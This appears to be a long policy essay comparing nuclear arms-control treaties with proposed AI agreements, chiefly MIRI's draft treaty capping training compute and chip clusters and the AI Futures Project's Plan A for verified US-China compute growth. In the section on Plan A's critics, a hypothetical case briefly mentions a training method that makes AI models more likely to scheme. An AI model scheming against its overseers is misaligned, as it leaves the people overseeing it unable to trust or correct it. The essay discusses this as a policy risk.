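New START's elimination procedures were less demanding than START I's. To remove a submarine's launch tubes from the count, START I required the owner to cut out the whole missile section. New START required the owner to remove only the hatches and a few other parts, and disabled tubes could stay on the same submarine as working ones. An owner could convert a bomber by altering its weapons bays or launch equipment so that they could no longer take nuclear weapons. It could also devise its own procedure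 for silos and bombers. It might have to demonstrate the result, but the other side had no right to reject it.

The United States disabled four tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all, and converted 30 in-service B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. On the day of the deadline, Russia's foreign ministry objected that it could not verify that these changes permanently ruled out nuclear use. If all these tubes and bombers had still counted, the American total would have been 886 instead of 800.

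The United States considered a launcher eliminated once it could no longer fire a nuclear weapon, while Russia wanted proof that it could never be converted back. The treaty supported the American position because it gave Russia no veto over the procedure. But Russia had reason to worry that conversions could be reversed. In 2024 the US Air Force estimated that making some B-52s nuclear-capable again would cost $4.5 million (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). In July 2026, after the treaty had expired, a Russian envoy said that the United States had confirmed it was ready to re-equip some of its aircraft for nuclear weapons (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*).

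The CFE Treaty handled changes of method better than New START did. The CFE's joint commission had to approve a cheaper way to disable a tank before anyone could use it, so the parties had to settle any disagreement first. New START's commission could only discuss the complaint, which was still unresolved when the treaty ended.

### What was lost first

The two countries stopped inspections by agreement in 2020 because of COVID-19, and in February 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the most it allowed. The United States tried to restart inspections in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused, according to NTI. On 21 February 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. A week later, Russia gave formal notice ending its part in data exchanges and inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin's conditions for resuming were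 that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks.

Russia promised to stay within the three limits all the same, and the United States made a similar promise. Using satellites, each side could still make a fair estimate of how many launchers the other had, but not of how many warheads were inside its missiles.

The ability to check the 1,550-warhead limit was therefore lost first. A country could have exceeded the limit without building anything new, by putting stored warheads back on its missiles. START I's cruder rule would have been easier to keep checking, because it needed only a count of launchers. Counting loaded warheads is more accurate, but it depends on the other side's cooperation every year.

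Knowledge of the spare missiles was lost next. New START had never limited their number, and without notifications the lists of each missile's location went out of date. The older data on launchers stayed useful longer because silos and submarines take years to build.

When the treaty expired, so did its bans on interfering with the other side's satellites and on hiding forces from them. Expertise may be harder to replace than these bans. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that funding cuts at three US government bodies have reduced the capacity to carry out a new agreement.

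### Expiry, and what has followed

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but Washington never formally replied. New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" in a post (quoted in Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What’s Next?*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

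The six months passed without a treaty. In August Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were holding no dialogue on the subject. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. China has always refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

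That morning Trump had told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, China asks whether the United States will give up 2,000 of its own. He called deep American cuts "a hard thing". But Xi's statement for the summit left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

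## The 2025 MIRI draft agreement: limits on training runs and chip clusters

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, published a draft AI treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep anyone from building *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until someone can do so safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

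The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council and bring in as many other countries as they could. The authors estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped.

### Three training limits and a line at 16 chips

Article IV sorts training runs by FLOP. Developers need no permission for runs below 10²² FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must show their code and data to the treaty's technical body before training, and may use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve the run in writing. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal, though the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP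 applies to further training of models that exist when the agreement takes effect.

These limits are strict compared with those in other proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals, including this one, that would ban training above a fixed number of FLOP, and the other three set that number at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

Because chips can use longer or shorter number formats, the draft counts a training run's FLOP as either its total operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. A developer therefore cannot lower the count by changing formats. Article II also assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so other states don't have to prove what a half-finished model would have become. Similarly, the INF type rules meant that the treaty's parties didn't have to prove the range of every missile.

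Article V requires any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips form a group if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work together on one task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

At the fastest realistic speed, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with unmonitored chips could therefore do a run that needs approval, but a banned run would take too long to be practical. This protection would fail if developers learned to train one model across many small groups of chips, and the draft also restricts research on that.

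### A cut for new models but not for old ones

Developers passed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit some time ago. By MIRI's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The largest legal training run would use a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 and less than a tenth of that used for GPT-4.

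But DeepSeek-R1 itself would stay in use. The authors counted between 50 and 100 models above the line in mid-2025, and many of these could not be recalled because their developers had published the weights. The commentary cites START I and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as precedents for setting a limit below what states already have. Those treaties required their parties to scrap missiles and warships, whereas the MIRI draft would let everyone keep their existing models as long as new ones are smaller.

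Owners also keep their chips and can go on running existing models. Factories can go on making chips wherever monitors can track the output, though the Executive Council can choose to cap annual production. The AI capability a country uses might well rise as its chips move from training to inference.

A few clauses could take chips out of service. Under Article VII, owners must switch off chips if inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing. The technical body could also slow the connections between chips so that the chips can run a model but not train one, which is a little like the INF rule that kept missiles 1,000 kilometres from their launchers. Under Article XV, a state that withdraws must hand over or disable all its covered chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, which would be the draft's largest hardware cut.

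Leaving old models in use makes sense only if they are fairly harmless. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that if a developer trained a catastrophically dangerous model, including one that could automate much of AI research, governments would have to monitor inference too, even on small clusters, because the owner could not prove that it had deleted the model. In August 2025 the MIRI draft judged that existing models could not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. That was sixteen months ago, and the judgement may no longer hold.

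### Six stages, only one of which cuts anything

Appendix C presents a hypothetical scenario, rather than a recommendation, for how the world might reach the agreement and what might follow. The scenario has six stages, with no dates and no formal conditions for moving from one to the next.

| Stage | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First steps | The United States and China pledge not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They track chips and research at home and declare some of the data | Makes AI more visible |
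| 2. Regular contact | They report confidentially each year on important AI systems, hardware and data centres, and give notice of large training runs | Makes AI more visible |
| 3. Negotiation | They negotiate the training ban and chip rules, and test ways to check how chips are used | Makes AI more visible |
| 4. The agreement | All its measures take effect | Cuts the size of new training runs, freezes some research and puts chips under monitoring |
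| 5. Preparation | Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and governments on its social effects | Keeps the freeze |
| 6. Superintelligence | The world puts those solutions into practice and keeps safety controls | Relaxes the freeze |

The third stage's title mentions limits, but its steps are negotiations and tests. All the restrictions are introduced together in the fourth stage. MIRI's stages mostly lead up to a treaty, whereas the parties to INF, CFE and START I agreed on the final numbers first and then spread the cuts over three to seven years.

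Interim ceilings would be easy to write. The parties could ban runs above 10²⁶ FLOP in the first year, 10²⁵ in the second and 10²⁴ in the third. Each side could then see whether the other complied before accepting a tighter limit. Anyone who shares the concerns behind the draft would object that the first two years would still allow runs that might produce something dangerous. Going straight to the final limit is also less risky with AI than it was with missiles, because a country that caught its rival cheating could restart its own training quickly.

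The draft does have a dated schedule for finding chips. Appendix D starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could break the training ban soonest:

| Clusters above | Monitoring begins by | Time a cluster of this size needs for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

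The deadlines closely match the training times only for the smallest clusters in each band. A cluster of 5,000 H100s could finish a banned run in under two and a half days, more than a week before its deadline. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty text, since Article V gives states 120 days to bring every covered cluster into declared facilities, but Appendix D allows two years for the smallest.

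This is a baseline declaration made in stages. It lets inspectors cover most of the world's AI chips quickly, because most of them are in a few large data centres. The authors acknowledge that the stages also give states more time to hide chips. Article V forbids splitting a cluster into smaller groups to avoid having it counted, but a state could split its clusters before the agreement took effect, as the Soviet Union moved its tanks beyond the Urals before signing the CFE Treaty.

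### Why a limit on FLOP needs a limit on research

Under a fixed ceiling, algorithmic progress would still let developers build more capable models every year. MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years into the agreement a legal training run could produce a model that would have required 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, more than twice the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. The chip rule would weaken too. Keeping the same protection after two years would require lowering the threshold from 16 chips to about two, and eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers.

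Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on training across scattered sites, better AI chips and better ways to make them. Officials would allow some of this work under monitoring and prohibit the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. No arms treaty in the previous sections went this far. START I let both sides design new missiles, and even the INF Treaty banned producing and testing missiles but not studying them.

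Research is also harder to detect than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had made about half of those innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, well under the 16 that the draft leaves unmonitored. Some ideas work in small experiments but fail at larger scale, so researchers still need bigger clusters to find out which ones matter. The chip rules could therefore slow secret research, but they would not stop it.

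The draft relies mainly on monitoring people. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and work inside high-risk organisations. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. Scher lists 28 measures, including sting operations and rewards for whistleblowers, and guesses that a ban would reduce research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level.

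That plan depends on people doing the research, but Scher expects AI systems to be doing much of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people, though monitoring them intensively would raise fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring researchers the same way.

### What comes from the arms treaties and what is missing

The commentary names a precedent for nearly every article. The INF Treaty's use of inspectors at factory gates is a model for monitoring chip production. START I's exchange of coordinates and site diagrams is a model for the chip register, which would list serial numbers and be updated every 90 days. START I also kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier, and under the draft, states would keep AI chips apart from other computers for the same reason. Sharing data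 from missile tests is a precedent for giving access to records of what chips do. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, is a precedent for a numerical limit on training.

Broken and surplus chips still count under the draft until officials certify their destruction, much as a silo did under START I. The draft leaves the physical steps for destroying chips to an unwritten annex, whereas the CFE Treaty specified how close to the breech a tank's gun had to be cut.

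The challenge inspections are modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, except that the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. The council's first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under INF and START I, each side had a quota of inspections that the other could not veto.

Article XII allows states to use sabotage or military strikes as a last resort against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including countries that never joined. None of the four arms treaties authorised force. The authors say that states would act this way anyway, and that spelling out the rules improves deterrence and limits abuse.

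The draft sets no ceiling on how many chips a country may own, so it also has no interim ceilings or reduction liabilities. This omission may become more serious the longer the agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in which chip stocks keep growing. It models a different proposal, but the problem would be similar here. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. If total compute doubled every six months, the same country would need less than six months after two years of pause. The other side would have less time to respond to cheating, and in Gan's example voluntary cooperation becomes unsustainable after about 19 months. The figures are illustrative, but the reasoning holds wherever compute keeps growing. MIRI's restrictions on chip research would slow that growth, and a production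 cap could nearly stop it if the Executive Council chose to impose one.

### When would the limits end?

The agreement has no end date. The authors suggest that governments might lift the limits once AI safety researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and experts agree that their methods work, with strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build the technology. The treaty text includes none of these conditions and provides only for a review every three years. Any amendment needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep the limits indefinitely.

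Older treaties offer little help in deciding when limits on AI should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed agreements including START I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Paris climate agreement, and found that none set criteria for ending once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early. The lack of such criteria is less surprising in START I, because its parties did not plan to rebuild the missiles they cut. Limits on AI are supposed to be temporary, so their parties need to know what conditions must be met before the limits can be lifted.

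Finke calls such a test a *relaxation condition*. When the parties meet it, the compute limit rises, probably in several steps. A good condition would track the real danger, be easy to verify, leave states some freedom and have a precedent. No single condition does well on all four. A fixed expiry date is simple and familiar, but the date may arrive before AI is safe. Progress in safety research tracks the danger much more closely, but experts may disagree about how much is enough. If the condition were a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident.

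Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. This would force a decision, but it would also give a country that wanted to resume training a reason to reject every proposal and wait.

The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, compared with six under START I and three under New START, while Finke recommends four. MIRI's longer period protects the countries that stay by giving them time to remove the departing state's chips. Finke's is meant to let a member respond to an outsider that is catching up, and is based on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far, which took about four months. That estimate suits a limit near the scale of the largest current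 training runs. Under MIRI's limit, an outsider with 1,000 H100s could match the largest legal run in 12 days, and could probably set up a site that small in less than four months.

### Costs and objections

MIRI concedes that its draft agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI. It would also impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. A reader who thinks the risk is far smaller has much less reason to accept them.

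The obvious objection is that no government would sign the agreement. MIRI agreed in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and the leading proposals of 2026 still go no further than pacing AI development. MIRI replies that many policies lack political support until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them possible. That is a good reason to have a text ready, but it does not make this draft more likely to be adopted.

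Others would rather wait to stop until the danger is clearer. The paper argues that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that controlling a model after it exists is much harder than not training it. Critics also worry about a system that tracks researchers and centralises computing. The paper replies that superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people control of the most powerful technology ever built. This reply assumes that someone could control superintelligence, which weakens the comparison because the paper elsewhere considers such control unlikely with current methods.

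One technical objection is that the technology for monitoring chips is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises several similar proposals for relying on technology that does not yet work well enough. The MIRI researchers think that secure monitoring built into chips could take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would rely on inspectors at the data centres and on switching chips off where the inspectors were unsure.

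Some critics think the plan is too permissive because it leaves the chips intact. A government that broke the agreement could start a large training run at once, leaving the others little time to stop it. The authors estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the parties destroyed their chips and closed the factories. The authors chose monitoring because they think it can work and because existing AI is useful, but they say they may not have struck the best balance.

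## Plan A: a proposed US-China agreement on declared computing power

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that makes forecasts about AI, published a very different plan. *AI 2040* recommends an agreement between the United States and China, called Plan A, and tells the story of how it might go. The group describes it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They chose a story because they think most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a detailed account of how they would succeed.

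Plan A would let both countries go on building chips and training better models at an agreed speed, with each able to see what the other is doing, whereas the MIRI draft would shrink new training runs and keep them small, perhaps for decades. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 without an agreement, and in the story the agreement delays it until 2040.

### From a halt in 2029 to a restart in 2040

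| Date | Step | Effect on chips | Effect on AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Both countries declare their chips | None | None |
| 2029 | They stop large-scale AI research and training for about six months | Idles some or redirects them | Stops the growth |
| About 2030 | They move chips into audited sites | Moves them | Decides who may train what |
| Early 2030s | They raise a shared ceiling on capability | The stock grows | Rises at an agreed rate |
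| 2035 | They pause at the level of top human experts | No cut | Holds the best models at that level |
| 2040 | They resume work towards superintelligence | No cut | Rises again |

The first step is for each government to make a baseline declaration of its computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how each would check the other's declaration. Most AI chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide. Inspectors would use chip companies' sales records to find most of the rest. The two countries would also take joint control of new chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. Auditors in the factories would ensure that every chip went to a licensed customer. American inspectors did a similar job at the Votkinsk missile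 factory under the INF Treaty.

The only step that reduces anything is the halt, which reduces training. According to the *ai 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, governments could enforce the halt with declarations and physical inspections, without seeing each other's code. David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready. A training pause today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down altogether. That would also take AI away from its users, so the capability in use would fall for a few months.

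Moving the chips changes what they are used for. The supplement describes inference sites, which run only approved models, and research sites, the only places where anyone may train new ones. American and Chinese auditors monitor both. Companies still own the research sites, but almost all their methods become public, while the model weights stay on site. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop.

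After that, the number of chips grows quickly. In the story, the American government pays every citizen a dividend that follows the production of computing power, and it rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

Plan A includes one very large cut in hardware, but it would happen only if the agreement failed. Each country would build its new data centres where the other could seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each would destroy its own chips rather than lose them to the other. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". In the MIRI draft's milder version, a state that withdraws must hand over or disable its chips.

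### The chips that nobody declares

Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. It assumes that a cheating government hides the other 1.5 percent and uses them to train the most dangerous AI it can. None of the four arms treaties made an explicit allowance like this for hidden weapons.

In the discussion below its announcement, the AI Futures Project said that in its scenario the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them work on AI research. A secret Chinese project has about 500,000. If those are 1.5 percent of China's chips, China has about 33 million, or a sixth of the world total, but the AI Futures Project may have reached the 500,000 figure another way.

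A secret project with half a million H100s could finish a training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 minutes. But the open projects would have 200 times as many H100s, and Plan A calculates that the secret project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence.

Growth also makes the hidden chips matter less. If the declared stock grew tenfold and the hidden stock stayed the same, the hidden share would fall from 1.5 percent to 0.15 percent. That may explain why the plan elsewhere aims to verify 99.9 percent of all compute. If both countries instead scrapped nine tenths of their declared chips, the hidden share would rise from 1.5 percent to 13 percent.

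This is one reason the authors prefer controlled growth to a long freeze. Another is that treaties don't last. Alexander's main precedent, START I and New START, held for about thirty years in total. The authors would rather use the time a treaty lasts to make AI safe than have the race restart from the same place when it ends. They also worry that better chips and methods will eventually let people train dangerous models on computers that a university department might own, and that no government could then be sure of finding them all.

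### Replacing the chips

The same group's previous scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), includes something closer to a reduction. It has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, both written as forecasts rather than advice. In the slowdown ending, the United States and China cooperate and replace their existing chips and national AI systems with jointly designed ones.

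A replacement like this could work as a reduction schedule if the parties counted only the old chips, and the CFE Treaty suggests how to keep the cuts proportional. Suppose the United States had 80 units of old computing power and China had 20. If each scrapped a quarter of its original stock at every stage, they would have 60 and 15 units after the first stage, then 40 and 10, then 20 and 5, and both would reach zero at the fourth. If each instead scrapped 10 units at every stage, China would have none of its own left after two stages, while the United States would still have 60.

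The order also matters because a government could claim to have retired its national AI system but keep a copy of the weights. The copy would be of little use once no remaining chip could run it, so the claim would become credible only when the last old chips were gone. Until then, the United States would keep its four-to-one advantage in old chips. China might accept that if its share of the new chips were large enough, but the parties would have to negotiate that share separately.

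### Who decides what is allowed?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A contains "only half of a deal". The plan explains in detail how to make computing power visible to both governments, but it has no procedures for deciding what anyone may do with that power. The United States and China would have to agree on how fast to raise the ceiling, which new methods to ban, and whether a given model exceeds the limit.

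The plan relies on openness to settle such questions. The essay *total research transparency would be nice*, which supports the idea, calls openness the main way the parties would decide on rules. Everyone would see all the research, and if one side disliked something, the two sides would talk and might agree to ban it. The essay also argues that thousands of outside experts would catch mistakes and violations that a small office of auditors would miss.

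But two governments can detect a problem and still be unable to resolve it. New START's commission could only discuss Russia's complaint about the converted American launchers, and Plan A, as its critics describe it, would leave the United States and China in much the same position.

One critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement describes a hypothetical case. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become more capable, but the standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and dozens of other complaints to handle, and by the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. A month later there are signs that the method makes models more likely to scheme, and the president has to decide whether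 to threaten war on the basis of a test score. The critic doubts that a system like this could slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two.

Plan A's proposal to publish every new method was meant to remove the incentive to look for them, since competitors could copy the results at once. But another commenter says that Romeo Dean, a co-author, has since accepted on a podcast that the plan must rely mainly on regulation. That makes the missing procedures more important.

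### Would either government sign?

Auditors, factory controls and customer records would show where chips are, but governments also need a reason to join. In Astral Codex Ten's account, China agrees because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Moscow objected to the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent. Plan A would instead require the United States to give up its lead, and the account assumes a wise president who understands why it should.

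A commenter on the announcement argues that Plan A treats China as a single actor, when Xi Jinping and a small circle around him would be the ones signing. The agreement might make the average Chinese citizen much richer but leave those leaders with less power. The reply is that they would be worse off without an agreement, since a country that loses the race to superintelligence may see its government overthrown. This would persuade Chinese leaders only if they expect superintelligence soon, and the person replying concedes that they seem to treat AI as just another important economic and military technology.

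Other commenters criticize the details. One doubts that Mongolia could power the American data centres, and the authors reply that the builders would need new power stations wherever they built.

### Ordinary hardware and dry tinder

Plan A tracks specialised chips, so it would fail if people could train dangerous models with only a few of them. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Over the five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, cheaper chips alone would cut the cost of a billion-dollar training run to about $170 million. A commenter who also counts better software estimates $1 million to $10 million. Most of the danger therefore comes from algorithmic progress, which Plan A tries to slow while making every new method public.

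Some critics want to restrict what researchers may publish and teach, as the MIRI draft would. Plan A replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether a model is safe. Restricting publication also would not keep the agreement stable for long, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.

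Tom Davidson's criticism is the most relevant to a reduction. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* summarises it as the problem of "dry tinder": the plan adds an enormous number of chips that only rules prevent from being used to develop more powerful AI, and if the rules broke down, their owners could redirect them quickly. Gan's model of a pause with growing chip stocks points to the same danger. The article accepts that a version of Plan A could limit computing power instead of methods, and says that this version would be easier to enforce.

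Another critic asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A would not go further and destroy many of the chips, the factories and the machines that make the factories' equipment. The critic estimated that if the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate a new agreement. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry was that a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips, which would gain little advantage in a world full of data centres, might gain a large one in a world that had destroyed most of its chips. The critic answered that a project that size would probably be discovered, and that its chips would wear out after about five years with no way to replace them.

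The choice between growth and destruction depends heavily on how likely a secret project is to stay secret, and neither side has good evidence on that. Destroying the factories would at least leave more time to respond if one country withdrew, as the United States did from the INF Treaty and Russia did from the CFE Treaty.

### What would a party have to show?

Each of the four treaties gave a party a test to meet by a certain day. Plan A's test is of another kind:

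| Agreement | Date | What a party has to show |
|---|---|---|
| INF | Month 29 | It has no more than 200 attributed warheads on its intermediate-range missiles |
| CFE | Month 16 | It has removed at least a quarter of its liability in each category |
| START I | Month 36 | It has no more than 2,100 delivery vehicles and 9,150 attributed warheads |
| New START | 5 February 2018 | It has no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads and 800 launchers in all |
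| Plan A | Every day | Its declared chips are in audited sites and have done only permitted work |

An arms inspector could count the remaining weapons on the day of the deadline or a week later, but a chip looks the same whether or not it has been used for a banned training run. To prove compliance with Plan A, a party would therefore need a continuous record of how its chips had been used that the other side had reason to trust.

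Members of the group have since worked on such records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their computing power and let outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any plan to slow AI needs these audited reports, unless the plan is simply to switch the chips off.

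*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the reports would work. A company would log each job's chip type, hours used and purpose. In the paper's example, a company without limits uses 66 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable. Under pacing, it uses 20 percent for that and 51 percent to serve customers. Dean and Larsen think the basic method would be too easy to cheat, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to. If that means 6 percent of a company's computing power, it is four times the share of chips that Plan A assumes a government could hide.

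An AI agreement could use these reports as the basis for the dated targets that Plan A lacks. The parties might agree to spend at most 40 percent of their chip-hours on more capable AI in the first year and 20 percent in the second. This schedule would have the same weakness as the CFE Treaty's interim percentages, which did not limit the total. A company could go from 66 percent to 20 percent and still do more of this research than before if its total computing power more than tripled. To prevent this, the parties would need to cap the chip-hours themselves.

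## Computing power: the part of AI most like a missile launcher

A cap on chip-hours depends on knowing how many chips each side has. Arms inspectors solved a similar problem for silos and submarine tubes, and their methods suit chips better than they suit any other part of AI.

### From the factory to the shredder

Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022, according to the research group Epoch AI in *What you need to know about AI chips*. Nearly all leading AI chips come from one company, TSMC, which makes most of them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on three makers of high-speed memory and on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at the plants in Taiwan could count most of the world's new AI chips. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, so Beijing and Taipei might have a long dispute over who sends the inspectors.

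A missile became subject to START I's limits when it first left the factory. The same rule would suit chips because they later spread to data centres around the world. A register could list each chip by its own number, as the MIRI draft proposes. Nvidia already builds a unique cryptographic key into every H100, so an inspector could confirm a chip's identity without relying on a printed label.

Destroying chips would be easier than destroying tanks. The CFE Treaty needed detailed instructions for destroying them because army workshops can weld a tank back together, but nobody can repair a shredded chip. Inspectors would want to test each chip before it was shredded, to make sure its owner was giving up working computing power.

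Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is outside this supply chain. Export controls cut it off from TSMC, and the separate chain it now uses accounted for about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. An agreement would therefore also need inspectors at Chinese factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the period in which so few factories make the world's chips may be ending, and that the tools for monitoring chips may take as long to develop.

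Chips are also much smaller than launchers. Satellite images cannot show individual chips, but they can show a large data centre and the power lines that feed it. A chip draws about 1,000 watts, and the equipment around it roughly doubles that, so 100,000 chips need around 200 megawatts. Small groups of chips are much harder to spot.

### Perhaps 50 million H100-equivalents

Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), put the world's stock of AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and found that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI puts Google's holdings at about 5 million, a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

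Epoch AI's growth rates give a rough estimate of just over 50 million for the end of 2026. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were added that year. Since 2024, the computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that held through 2026, they added another 33 million. The same calculation from Stanford HAI's figure gives a total of about 46 million.

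The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The American lead since 2022, about seven to one, is much larger than the Soviet lead in warheads under the INF Treaty, which was less than four to one. Setting the same interim ceilings for both countries could leave China with nothing to cut for years, as happened with Belmar, so the CFE Treaty's percentage cuts look like a better model.

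Rapid growth in the stock of chips makes some treaty features matter more than they did for missiles. START I took 40 months to enter into force, and both arsenals shrank during that time. A stock of chips that grew 2.5-fold each year would increase more than twentyfold over the same period. Growth at that rate would also undo a 50 percent cut in about nine months. An agreement to reduce chips would therefore need a production ban like the INF Treaty's from the first day, or at least a limit on new chips.

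Under the CFE Treaty, armies scrapped their oldest tanks first. Governments would do the same with chips, and they would lose even less by it. By the estimates above, chips delivered before 2024 supply only about 4 percent of today's computing power. If the parties counted every chip equally, a government could scrap millions of old ones and lose very little computing power.

### Choosing a unit

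Counting chips would also be unfair to China. According to 何, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

H100-equivalents account for differences in chip performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number an H100 can perform. Google's TPUv7 chip scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Much like START I's attribution of warheads, this method assigns each type a number based on its specifications, regardless of what a particular chip is doing. Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations because AI companies now use them widely for training and inference.

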